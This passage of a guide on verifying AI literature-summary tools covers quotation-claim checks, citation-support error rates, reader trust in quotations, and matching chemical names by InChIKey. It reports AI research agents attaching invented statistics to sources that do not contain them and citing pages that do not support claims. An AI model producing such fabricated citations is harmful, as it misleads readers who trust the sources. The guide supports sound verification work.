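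The ranking may not hold for other documents either. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), NotebookLM did best, with made-up or false material in 2 of its 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. Several of the errors in that study were invented quotations, a kind of error that Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't find in any of the tables.

### Asking for a table

The script could check all 302 quotations in Claude Code's table because each was in its own cell, next to the article and page it came from. In the written reviews, the quotations were scattered through thousands of words, and a person had to find each one and open the right PDF, so most of Claude Code's prose went unchecked.

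Missing quotations are also easier to spot in a table than in prose, because they leave empty cells. A checker can sort the table and start with the quotations that the script marked as altered or absent.

Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking a tool for a table as well as a written review. The two need separate checks, because the review can contain a quotation that isn't in the table. Checking is simplest if the tool numbers the table's rows and cites a row number after each sentence of the review, which makes any quotation without a row easy to spot.

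## Checking that the quotation supports the claim

In the creatine answer, the quotation "did not improve recall versus placebo" contradicts the claim beside it, that creatine improved recall. The quotation would still pass every check in the previous section, so someone has to compare it with the claim to catch the contradiction.

Checking that the quotation supports the claim takes two readings. In the first, the checker reads only the quotation and gives the claim one of the same three labels: supported, contradicted or not stated.

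Then the checker finds the quotation in the paper and reads the whole paragraph. "Did not improve recall versus placebo" has no subject, so the checker learns from the first reading only that something failed to improve recall. The paragraph gives the name, creatine ethyl ester, which lets the checker see the second error in the claim. If the two readings lead to different labels, the checker uses the one from the paragraph. The paragraph may show that a quotation starting with "it" supports the claim, or the next sentence may weaken a quotation that seemed to support the claim firmly.

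*CompareDR* gives its language-model judge rules for several awkward cases. The judge must respect every condition, date and denominator. It may combine two passages to support a claim, but it may not supply a missing premise. It must not count a result obtained under different conditions, or a source it couldn't open, as contradicting the claim.

The quotation needs a separate label from the claim. If the tool had put the same quotation beside the claim that reaction time fell by 12 ms, the abstract would still support the claim, but the quotation wouldn't. Such an error doesn't mislead anyone about the trial, but it wastes the time of anyone verifying the claim. The checker should also save the quotation, because another run of a tool such as Elicit may show a different one, as the section on error rates explains.

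A quotation can support a claim and still come from a weak study. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The third depends on the study's design, age and participants, so answering it means judging the paper rather than the tool.

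### Five common mismatches

The examples in this table are invented. They are based on an imaginary full paper on the creatine ethyl ester trial, with participants aged 18 to 35. In every example, "the supplement" means creatine ethyl ester.

| Mismatch | Claim | Quotation | What the paper shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | The supplement improved recall | "did not improve recall versus placebo" | The claim omits "not" | Contradicted |
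| Aim quoted as a result | The supplement improves attention | "the supplement improves attention" | The sentence begins "We set out to test whether" | Not stated |
| Earlier work quoted as the paper's own finding | The trial found that the supplement reduces fatigue | "the supplement reduced fatigue in shift workers" | The sentence describes another team's study | Not stated |
| Wrong outcome or group | The supplement speeds up reactions in older adults | "reaction time fell by 12 ms" | Nobody in the trial was over 35 | Not stated |
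| Quotation cut before its qualification | The supplement improved mood | "mood scores rose in the supplement group" | The sentence continues "and rose equally with placebo" | Contradicted |

From the quotation alone, a reader can detect only the dropped negation. Even that can be easy to miss, because papers often express a negative result without the word "not", as in "failed to reach significance" or "was similar in both groups".

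A paper's aim or an earlier study's result reads like a finding once the tool has cut off the start of the sentence. A reference number at the end of the sentence or a word such as "previously" often shows that the result comes from an earlier study. The section the sentence comes from is also a clue. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes introductions as the place for background claims, methods sections for claims about procedure, and results sections for empirical findings. If a tool offers a sentence from the introduction as a finding, the checker should look for the same result later in the paper.

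A wrong outcome or group is harder to spot because the topic is right and the number may match exactly. It helps to compare the claim with the paragraph item by item: who took part, what they received, what the researchers compared it with, and what they measured.

Word-for-word quotations that lose context they need may be fairly rare. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three deep-research systems, in which several language-model agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. Two of the systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent, copy extracts from web pages word for word. A language model compared each extract with its page and classified 3.8% of AI-Q's 189 extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's 110 as missing context they needed. The rates may be higher for extracts from scientific papers, which qualify their results more heavily than most web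 pages do.

### Why a tool picks the wrong quotation

Some tools write the claim first and then look for evidence. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives LaMDA and RARR as examples, and describes this approach as more flexible than citing while writing but less factually grounded. A search that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim can easily return one that contradicts it, and can return a top-ranked passage even when the claim is false.

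Tools that cite while they write can go wrong too. The experiment by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues in the first section showed that pasting in a few words could prompt a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism inside a model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Researchers gave a model short factual questions, each with one document, and told it to cite the document only if its answer used it. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, for example that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and once with a document that contained a sentence of the same form about something else. After the word "Kampala", the model could open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how likely the bracket was relative to the full stop.

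They then used a technique called activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces sets of numbers called activations. Van Dort and Heuss copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, to see which copies changed the preference for the bracket. They scored each copy as follows:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

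A score of 0 means that copying changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the model's full tendency to cite.

No single component controlled the citations. One important signal was a match between names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, an early layer changed the activations for the name in the document, and this information passed to the name in the question. Copying the activations at the name in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Further checks followed in the middle layers. Disrupting one component there removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%, perhaps because several conditions all had to hold.

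The activations at the answer, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive for the citation, although they should matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The researchers could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones, with a minor loss of accuracy.

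This suggests that the decision to cite is partly separate from the process that produces the answer. It isn't proof, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model arrived at its answers. When they amplified the same components on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which would be odd if those components dealt only with citations. In the test, matching the name was also enough to tell the relevant document from the unrelated one. A document that named Uganda but gave the wrong capital would have been closer to the creatine case. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so larger ones may work differently.

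In deep-research systems, errors can also arise as text passes from one agent to the next. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a weaker model. In AI-Q, the component that summarises all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. Agents also passed on some unsupported statistics word for word, along with a citation that had never supported them.

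In one experiment, the researchers gave the original extracts, instead of another agent's notes, to the agent that assembles AI-Q's reports. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain the gain, but it is also consistent with models introducing errors when they paraphrase.

### How often cited sources fail to support the claim

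The best-known figures come from medicine. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 common medical questions to seven language models. Their program, SourceCheckup, checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources to judge whether each source was relevant and supported the statement. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

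The percentages for responses look worse than those for statements because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If 30% of statements were unsupported, at random, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported. Slightly more than half of the responses from GPT-4o with web search were fully supported, so either its responses were short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them.

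Wu and colleagues published in April 2025, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The 2026 studies in the table below used newer models but also different counting methods.

| Study | System | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | About 30% of statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 23% to 61% of cited claims |
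| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q | 41% of sentences that needed a citation |
| Hirsch and colleagues | MS-Agent | 72% of such sentences |
| Hirsch and colleagues | TrajectoryKit | 93% of such sentences |
| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | Reddit Answers | 11% or 29% of claims, depending on the checker |

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from the three big companies, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. Fewer pages supported the claim itself, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject still can't assume that it supports the claim.

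When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still worked and were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

Their method may overstate the failures. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't intended to support. A language model judged the claims and marked uncertain cases as failures. The researchers adjusted the judging model after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

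The figures from Hirsch and colleagues include sentences with no citation, and MS-Agent sometimes cited its own notes instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit made more serious errors, repeatedly attaching invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. The sample was only 20 research questions, and the automated judge agreed with people on 76% of 50 test sentences.

Reddit Answers is the only product in the table that clearly resembles a tool with supporting quotations, because it quotes users' comments in its answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports an audit of 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers with two automated checkers. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked as unsupported by both. A published rate can therefore depend heavily on the checker, as a later section discusses.

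According to the news report *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, a team led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit at Salesforce tested AI search products on 303 queries. In ordinary search modes, between about a quarter and nearly half of the claims were unsupported, but for one deep-research product, 97.5% were.

Most of these systems cite web pages, not papers. Jeong's rates for biomedical citations, 10.6% and 15.9% depending on the judge, are lower than most of the rates here and are probably a better guide to literature-summary tools. But they too concern whole papers, and a single quotation can fail to support a claim that the full paper supports.

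### How quotations affect readers

The main argument for quotations is that they save time. One researcher interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues valued NotebookLM because it links a statement "to the place in the paper" it came from. But readers may see a quotation, assume that a person or tool has checked it, and read no further.

The closest test is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, 162 members of the public marked AI-generated answers as correct or incorrect. The answers were to questions about three popular articles on wildlife research, such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs from it, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

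The researchers chose the paragraphs by ranking them on the words they shared with the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. So this group often saw genuine passages beside a false claim, much like the reader of the creatine answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
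| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated from the two rows above) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The paragraphs cut checking time by more than a quarter, with no significant loss of accuracy. They also made people slightly too suspicious, so that they accepted 64.7% of the answers when 70% were correct. People who read the explanations were faster still, but they accepted most of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy looks respectable only because they also accepted nearly all the right ones.

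The difference matters for tools that show both a quotation and a sentence explaining why it supports the claim. Irons and colleagues argue that the paragraphs only helped people find information, whereas the explanations also recommended a decision. A checker can avoid some of the explanation's influence by deciding what the quotation establishes before reading the tool's reasoning.

The result may not apply to subtle errors. Many of the wrong answers were completely different from the right ones, for example Alberta instead of Scotland, which makes them easier to catch than a missing "not". For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article did best, though their lead over the paragraph group wasn't statistically significant. The participants also knew they were supposed to find mistakes.

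People who are just reading check much less. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer. Some people saw no citations and others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations got links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and the researchers report that even random ones did, though less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

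Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. They counted as checking if they moved the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer may have read a source. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but this could be because sceptical people check more. When they checked random citations, their trust was about the same as for answers with no citations.

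In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Warren and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a model's verdict on a claim and let them click to reveal two passages of evidence. 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. These results most likely differ from Ding and colleagues' because the participants had been asked to judge the claims. Having the passages one click away may also have helped.

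Some groups of readers seem more likely than others to notice that a citation is irrelevant. In *Search Arena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI answers to their own questions, users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that users comparing answers to scientific questions clearly preferred citations that were relevant and matched the text.

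*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, from 102 researchers. More citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, while a wider range of sources slightly increased it. So researchers seem less impressed by citations than the general public is. But choosing the better of two answers isn't the same as checking either of them, and neither platform tested quotations.

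Readers may trust AI-written text less and still keep as much of it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. The PaperTrail interface showed them which claims the papers supported, which had no support, and what the text had left out, while the ordinary interface showed only citations. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model, but they kept about as much of its text as with the ordinary interface. They liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time.

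The task may have encouraged this, because someone editing a draft can leave a sentence alone without deciding whether it is right. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to check the claims in an AI-written review one by one rather than use the review as a first draft. Someone checking claims one by one has to label each before moving on to the next.

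## Checking that the chemical is the right one

A quotation can match a claim in everything except the chemical. "Creatine ethyl ester" has only two more words than "creatine", and a hurried reader may skip them. A reader who doesn't know chemistry also can't tell whether such extra words matter. Sometimes they don't. For example, "creatine" and "creatine monohydrate" are interchangeable in many claims. So the checker has to find out whether the two names refer to the same substance and, if they don't, whether the difference matters for the claim.

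### Close names, different substances

Substances that people confuse are often close chemical relatives.

| Relationship | Example | Why the difference can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ester and parent acid | Aspirin and salicylic acid | Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping; salicylic acid is a wart treatment |
| Mirror-image forms | Dextromethorphan and levomethorphan | One is a cough medicine, the other a strong opioid |
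| Drug and metabolite | Terfenadine and fexofenadine | Terfenadine could disturb the heart's rhythm and left the market; fexofenadine is a common hay fever drug |
| Analogues that differ by one group | Theophylline and caffeine | One methyl group separates an asthma drug from the stimulant in coffee |
| Salt and free form | Creatine ethyl ester hydrochloride and creatine ethyl ester | A gram of the salt contains less of the ester |
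| Hydrate and water-free form | Creatine monohydrate and creatine | Water makes up 12% of the monohydrate's weight |

An ester forms when an acid joins with an alcohol. Mirror-image forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but arranged in space like a left and a right hand. A metabolite is a substance the body makes from another substance. A salt, such as a hydrochloride, pairs the molecule with an acid or a base. A hydrate holds water in its crystals.

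A result for an ester, a mirror-image form, a metabolite or an analogue is evidence about the related chemical only if the paper gives a reason to think so. For instance, the body may turn an ester back into its parent compound, but how much and how fast have to be measured. Regulators also list such substances separately. Health Canada's database of ingredients for natural health products has a separate entry for *Creatine ethyl ester*.

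Salts and hydrates are usually less of a problem, because they release the same active molecule once they dissolve. If a trial of creatine monohydrate found better recall, a summary that credits "creatine" could mislead readers about the dose but not the effect. Five grams of the monohydrate contain 4.4 g of creatine, while five grams of creatine ethyl ester hydrochloride would yield only about 3.4 g even if the body converted all of it. The form also matters for claims about melting point, solubility or shelf life, and for pills whose release speed depends on the salt.

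The opposite mistake is to treat one substance as two. Acetaminophen, paracetamol and Tylenol are names for the same drug, so a checker who compares only the names would report an error that isn't there.

### The Scopus AI case

There seem to be few published examples of a literature-summary tool merging two molecules, and there is no good estimate of how often it happens. The closest documented case is from physics. Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist at the ETH Zurich library, tried the test version of Scopus AI in October 2023 and described the case in 2024 in *There is More to Reliable Chatbots than Providing Scientific References*.

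Kubacka's dissertation had involved electromagnons, magnetic waves in a crystal that respond to the electric part of light. When asked what electromagnons are, Scopus AI answered that none of the abstracts it had found mentioned them. An ordinary search of the same database, for the same years, returned 78 documents. The tool then suggested a follow-up question on how electromagnons relate to magnons, and this time it gave a long answer citing two papers, neither of which was about electromagnons.

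In some places, the tool had copied a whole sentence from an abstract and changed only the main scientific term. In one answer, it replaced "ferron", a wave in materials with a built-in electric polarisation, with "electromagnon", a related kind of wave. In another, it replaced "superconducting spintronics", a field of research, with "electromagnon". This is the same error as crediting creatine with a result for creatine ethyl ester.

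Kubacka suspects that if specialised terms are rare in the training data, language models treat them as synonyms or never learn them. The failed search probably also contributed. The model received a question about electromagnons and abstracts about something else, and its answer combined the two. Kubacka noticed the error because of the dissertation, but still found that checking every word took too much attention to sustain. Elsevier markets the tool to people exploring unfamiliar fields, who would be much less likely to notice.

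This was one person's test of one term in an early version, which worked only from abstracts. Kubacka got no correct answers about electromagnons, so the current product can hardly be that bad. The case shows that a tool can make this kind of error even when given the right name, but not how often this happens.

### Why a model might swap one name for another

Several experiments suggest possible causes. None tested a literature-summary tool, and most used small or older models, so they suggest where to look for errors but not how many to expect.

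#### Familiar word endings

Many drug names have standard endings that show what kind of drug they are. The ending "-cillin", for example, is used for antibiotics related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use such an ending even when the drug doesn't exist. They took a list of 655 name parts kept by the American Medical Association, each with an example drug, and left out two irregular cases. For each of the rest, they compared three names: a real drug such as ampicillin, an invented one with a real ending such as "dimicillin", and a nonsense word such as "dimiglimto".

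Ten models had to choose a definition for each name, with "non-existent drug" among the options, and answer questions such as whether the drug is effective for a certain condition. The models treated invented drugs with real drug-name endings, such as "tablecillin", as real far more often than nonsense words. For three of the models, between 66% and 98% of the answers that accepted an invented or nonsense drug as real expressed no doubt.

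The researchers traced the claims in 70 answers that had accepted an invented drug as real. Of these, 55 (79%) contained facts about a real drug, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for another name of that drug. In 22 of the 55, every claim was true of some real drug, and the other 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones.

Real drugs can suffer from the same habit. To measure it, Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning of each real name with nonsense and recorded how likely the model still was to give the right answer:

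affix score = (probability with only the ending real − probability with a nonsense word) ÷ (probability with the real name − probability with a nonsense word)

Each drug's score is an average over ten invented versions of its name. A score of 1 means that the ending alone contributes as much to the model's answer as the whole name, and a score of 0 means that it contributes nothing. In three small open models, the ending was the main source of the answer for between 120 and 206 of the 653 drugs when the model chose a definition, and for between 39 and 110 when it answered open questions.

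Antazoline, an antihistamine, scored 2.27 in one of these models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. When asked about antazoline, the model described a drug that narrows blood vessels, as naphazoline does. For seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, it gave the targets and trial results of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It described minocycline and zolpidem, which had low affix scores, without confusing them with other drugs. In the definition task, drugs that were rarer in the model's training data tended to have higher affix scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.21).

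Asking a model for its reasons is unlikely to reveal that it relied on the ending of a drug's name. When OLMo had to explain its choices for 70 drugs that it recognised mainly by their endings, it picked the right definition for 56, but only three of those 56 explanations mentioned the ending.

These models were given only a name, whereas a literature-summary tool is given a passage from a paper. The tool's risk of error is probably greatest where the passage leaves something out. If the passage doesn't explain how a drug works, for example, the model may instead describe how a better-known drug with a similar name works.

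#### Restoring the expected name

A model can also replace a name that is clearly stated in the text. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, so that Confucius, for example, might become an American philosopher of the Civil War period. They had eight models summarise or rephrase the texts and counted how often the models restored the original names.

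The researchers altered the names in two ways. In one, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside a language model, then replaced the name with the word closest to the result. In the other, they had GPT-4o suggest a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The table shows the results for summaries as percentages of all altered names.

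| Model | Original restored, noise method | Original restored, plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3B | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 1B | 1.9% | 1.5% |

These rates look low partly because summaries leave out most names. GPT-4o omitted 83% of the names altered by the noise method. Of those that appeared in its summaries, in altered form, original form or both, it had restored about a third. With plausible substitutes, the share was about a tenth. The second figure is probably the better guide to chemical names, because creatine ethyl ester is plausible in an abstract about creatine.

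Larger models tended to restore more names than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they contain more knowledge. Names central to the text were the most at risk. With the noise method, GPT-4o restored 20.5% of them. It also restored 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Much of this gap exists because summaries rarely include anything from the end. Among names that did appear in the summary, it restored about 41% of those from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last.

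Some summaries contained both the original and the altered name, and the researchers used these to look for causes. They found three mechanisms:

- **Correction.** The model treats the altered name as a mistake and puts it right. Given a text that called Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, it answered that Everest is, not Kilimanjaro.
- **Confused reference.** The model loses track of whether two names mean the same thing. It may treat IBM and International Business Machines as two companies, or George Washington and the city as one subject.
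- **Conflation.** The model merges separate things into one event. A text in which one actor starred in a film and another won an award became a summary in which both starred in an award-winning film.

A model could turn creatine ethyl ester into creatine by treating the longer name as an error, treating the two names as synonyms, or merging the two arms of a trial that compared them. These explanations come only from summaries that contained both names, so they may not apply to summaries that leave out the original name.

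In the experiment, restoring the familiar name corrected a false statement in the text. In a chemistry paper, however, the unfamiliar name is usually correct, so a model that replaces it with a familiar one makes the summary both unfaithful to the paper and false.

When Li, Zhang and colleagues told the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge, the restoration rate roughly halved for GPT-4.1 (from more than 5% to less than 2.5%) and GPT-4o. Someone using a commercial tool can't usually change its built-in instructions but can add a similar instruction to their question. Nobody knows whether it would work as well there, since the researchers left scientific abstracts for future work.

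#### Brand and generic names

Even when a model can match two names for the same drug, it may answer questions differently depending on which name they use. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test called RABBITS from two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced generic names with brand names, for example ibuprofen with Advil. Two doctors removed questions that the swap had made wrong or ambiguous, which left 378 questions from one set and 348 from the other.

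The correct answers hadn't changed, but the models' accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 10. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97% of the time, so ignorance of the names doesn't explain the drop.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions, which mostly use generic names. They found 99% of the MedQA test questions in a large public collection of training text, compared with 34% of the MedMCQA questions. But scores fell further on MedMCQA, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

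A model that has learned two names for a chemical may still handle them inconsistently. For example, a tool may answer a question about Tylenol differently from one about acetaminophen, even with the same papers to draw on.

### Matching names to structures

The reliable way to check whether two chemicals are the same is to compare their structures. PubChem, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, links chemical names to structures and gives each compound a number, the CID. It also lists each compound's InChIKey, a 27-character code calculated from the structure.

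Creatine's InChIKey is CVSVTCORWBXHQV-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The first 14 letters represent the atoms and how they are joined. The next eight represent finer details, mainly the arrangement in space and any unusual isotopes, and "UHFFFAOY" means the structure specifies no such details. The last three letters record the key's type, its version, and whether the molecule has gained or lost hydrogen ions.

The procedure has six steps.

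1. List every substance in the claim and in the passage of the source that the claim rests on. Include abbreviations and stand-ins such as "CEE", "the ester" or "compound 3b".
2. Replace each stand-in with the full name. The methods section usually has the most exact one, including the salt or hydrate.
3. Write down which finding belongs to which substance. If an abstract compares creatine with creatine ethyl ester, both names are in the source, and a claim that swaps their results would pass a check of names alone.
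4. Look up each name in PubChem. Record the CID, the formula and the InChIKey, and make sure that the structure fits the name.
5. Compare the keys, using the table below.
6. Send every pair that disagrees to a chemist, with the claim, the passage and both structures.

| Result | What it usually means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The full keys match | One substance, whatever the names | Accept the name |
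| Only the first blocks match | The same atoms joined in the same way, but a different or unspecified arrangement in space, or different isotopes | Ask a chemist whether the difference affects the claim |
| The keys match once the water or salt part is gone | A hydrate or a salt | Check doses and physical properties |
| The keys still differ | Two substances | Record a substance error unless the chemist finds a fault in the lookup |
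| One name has no key | A plant extract, a mixture, a polymer or a failed search | Compare the descriptions by hand |

A program can do the lookups and comparisons for hundreds of claims. RDKit, a free software library for chemistry, can remove water and common salts from a structure and recalculate the key. The third step is harder to automate because it requires reading the sentence.

Comparing keys works better than comparing SMILES, another common way to write a structure as a line of text. PubChemLite's *Creatine*, an entry in a smaller version of PubChem, has the SMILES CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. NCATS, a US government research centre with its own register of substances, has CN(CC(O)=O)C(N)=N. These strings describe the same molecule with its branches written in a different order, and both records have the same InChIKey. The key also works for molecules that change form slightly. According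 to ChEBI's *creatine*, the molecule's hydrogen atoms can sit in several places in solution, but that entry has the same key as the other two.

#### Errors in the databases

Looking up a name can introduce the error the checker is trying to find. A record in ZINC, a database of compounds for drug research, lists creatine, creatine hydrate and a hydrochloride as names of one substance. A checker who relied on that list would wrongly conclude that all three are the same.

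NDClist's *Creatine Ethyl Ester*, a drug directory page, lists the formula in the InChIKey field and the InChIKey in the SMILES field. A program that copied these fields without checking them would find no match for the ester. CymitQuimica's *Creatine ethyl ester hydrochloride*, a chemical supplier's page, includes "H-Ile-OEt.HCl" among the synonyms, but that is shorthand for a salt of a different ester, made from the amino acid isoleucine.

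A checker should take the structure from PubChem, confirm it in a second database if the claim is important, and not treat a list of synonyms as proof. A drawing of the structure or a registry number in the paper itself is better evidence than any name.

#### Why not ask a language model?

Asking a chatbot whether two names mean the same molecule is quicker. The answer will often be right for well-known drugs, as the brand-name test showed, but the evidence is much less encouraging for closely related molecules.

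In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested seven open models on 896 approved drugs, identifying each drug by its common name, systematic name and SMILES. What a model could recall depended heavily on which of the three it was given. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry model, gave the correct medical use for 38.8% of the drugs from their common names but only 2.1% from their SMILES. It did better with SMILES when asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, scoring 94.6% compared with 76.7% from common names.

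The researchers then paired the structure of one drug with the name of another. When asked to identify the molecule, ChemDFM went by the wrong name 85.5% of the time, but its answers about the benzene ring still followed the structure, and it did not flag the conflict. The researchers also asked models directly whether a name and a structure belonged together. When the wrong name came from a similar molecule, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the mismatches. When given two names to choose from, they were right 56.4% to 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

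*How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also found that models rely on names. When the researchers hid the drug's name in questions about molecules or added a misleading one, accuracy fell by about 21%. It fell by only about 5% when they removed the structure.

Models are also poor at spotting mistakes in a description of a molecule. In *MolErr2Fix* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), chemists marked 1,193 errors in model-written descriptions of 525 molecules. The most common error, with 318 cases, was a wrong functional group, a cluster of atoms that gives a molecule much of its behaviour. Another 111 errors concerned the arrangement of atoms in space, which distinguishes mirror-image forms. The researchers then asked a range of models, including some that had written the descriptions, to identify the kinds of error in each description. The best, Grok-3, scored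 66.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and GPT-4o scored 51.0.

The models in these tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models would probably do better. But there is little reason to depend on a model for this step, because a database lookup takes seconds and gives the same answer every time. A model is more useful for finding the names in the text, which a person can then verify quickly.

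### Three pairs, worked through

The table applies the procedure to three pairs of substances. Citalopram and escitalopram are antidepressants.

| Substance | PubChem CID | InChIKey |
|---|---|---|
| Creatine | 586 | CVSVTCORWBXHQV-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Creatine ethyl ester | 10197817 | UFUWQSYRGLMLKP-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Citalopram | 2771 | WSEQXVZVJXJVFP-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Escitalopram | 146570 | WSEQXVZVJXJVFP-FQEVSTJZSA-N |
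| Creatine | 586 | CVSVTCORWBXHQV-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Creatine monohydrate | 80116 | MEJYXFHCRXAUIL-UHFFFAOYSA-N |

The first blocks for creatine and creatine ethyl ester don't match. The second blocks match only because neither structure specifies an arrangement in space, so this match doesn't show that the compounds are related. The formulas confirm the difference. Creatine is C4H9N3O2, while PubChemLite's *Creatine ethyl ester* is C6H13N3O2, which has two more carbon atoms and four more hydrogens. Neither name includes a salt or water that could explain the extra atoms. Attributing the ester's result to creatine is therefore a substance error.

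Many supplements contain the ester as its hydrochloride, which has a third key, beginning SZZVKHCNEZPXOL. If the tool wrote "creatine ethyl ester" and the paper used the hydrochloride, the keys would differ although the active molecule is the same. You can see this in the full InChI, the longer code from which a program calculates the key. The hydrochloride's InChI begins C6H13N3O2.ClH, with a full stop between the ester and the hydrogen chloride. Without the hydrogen chloride part, it is identical to the ester's InChI.

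**Citalopram and escitalopram.** Only the first blocks match, so the atoms are joined in the same way but arranged differently. Citalopram is an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms, and escitalopram is the form responsible for nearly all of the antidepressant effect. The most obvious danger is a wrong dose, because 20 mg of citalopram contains 10 mg of escitalopram. If a trial gave people 10 mg of escitalopram and the tool reports 10 mg of citalopram, the summary halves the amount of the active form. A claim that one of the two works better than the other would become meaningless if the tool merged them.

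In the key's second block, "UHFFFAOY" means that the structure specifies no arrangement. Citalopram's entry has it because the drug is a mixture, but a chemist who drew escitalopram and forgot to mark the arrangement would get the same key. When two keys differ only in the second block, the checker should look in the methods section for the prefixes "R-", "S-" or "es-", or for the word "racemic", which means an equal mixture.

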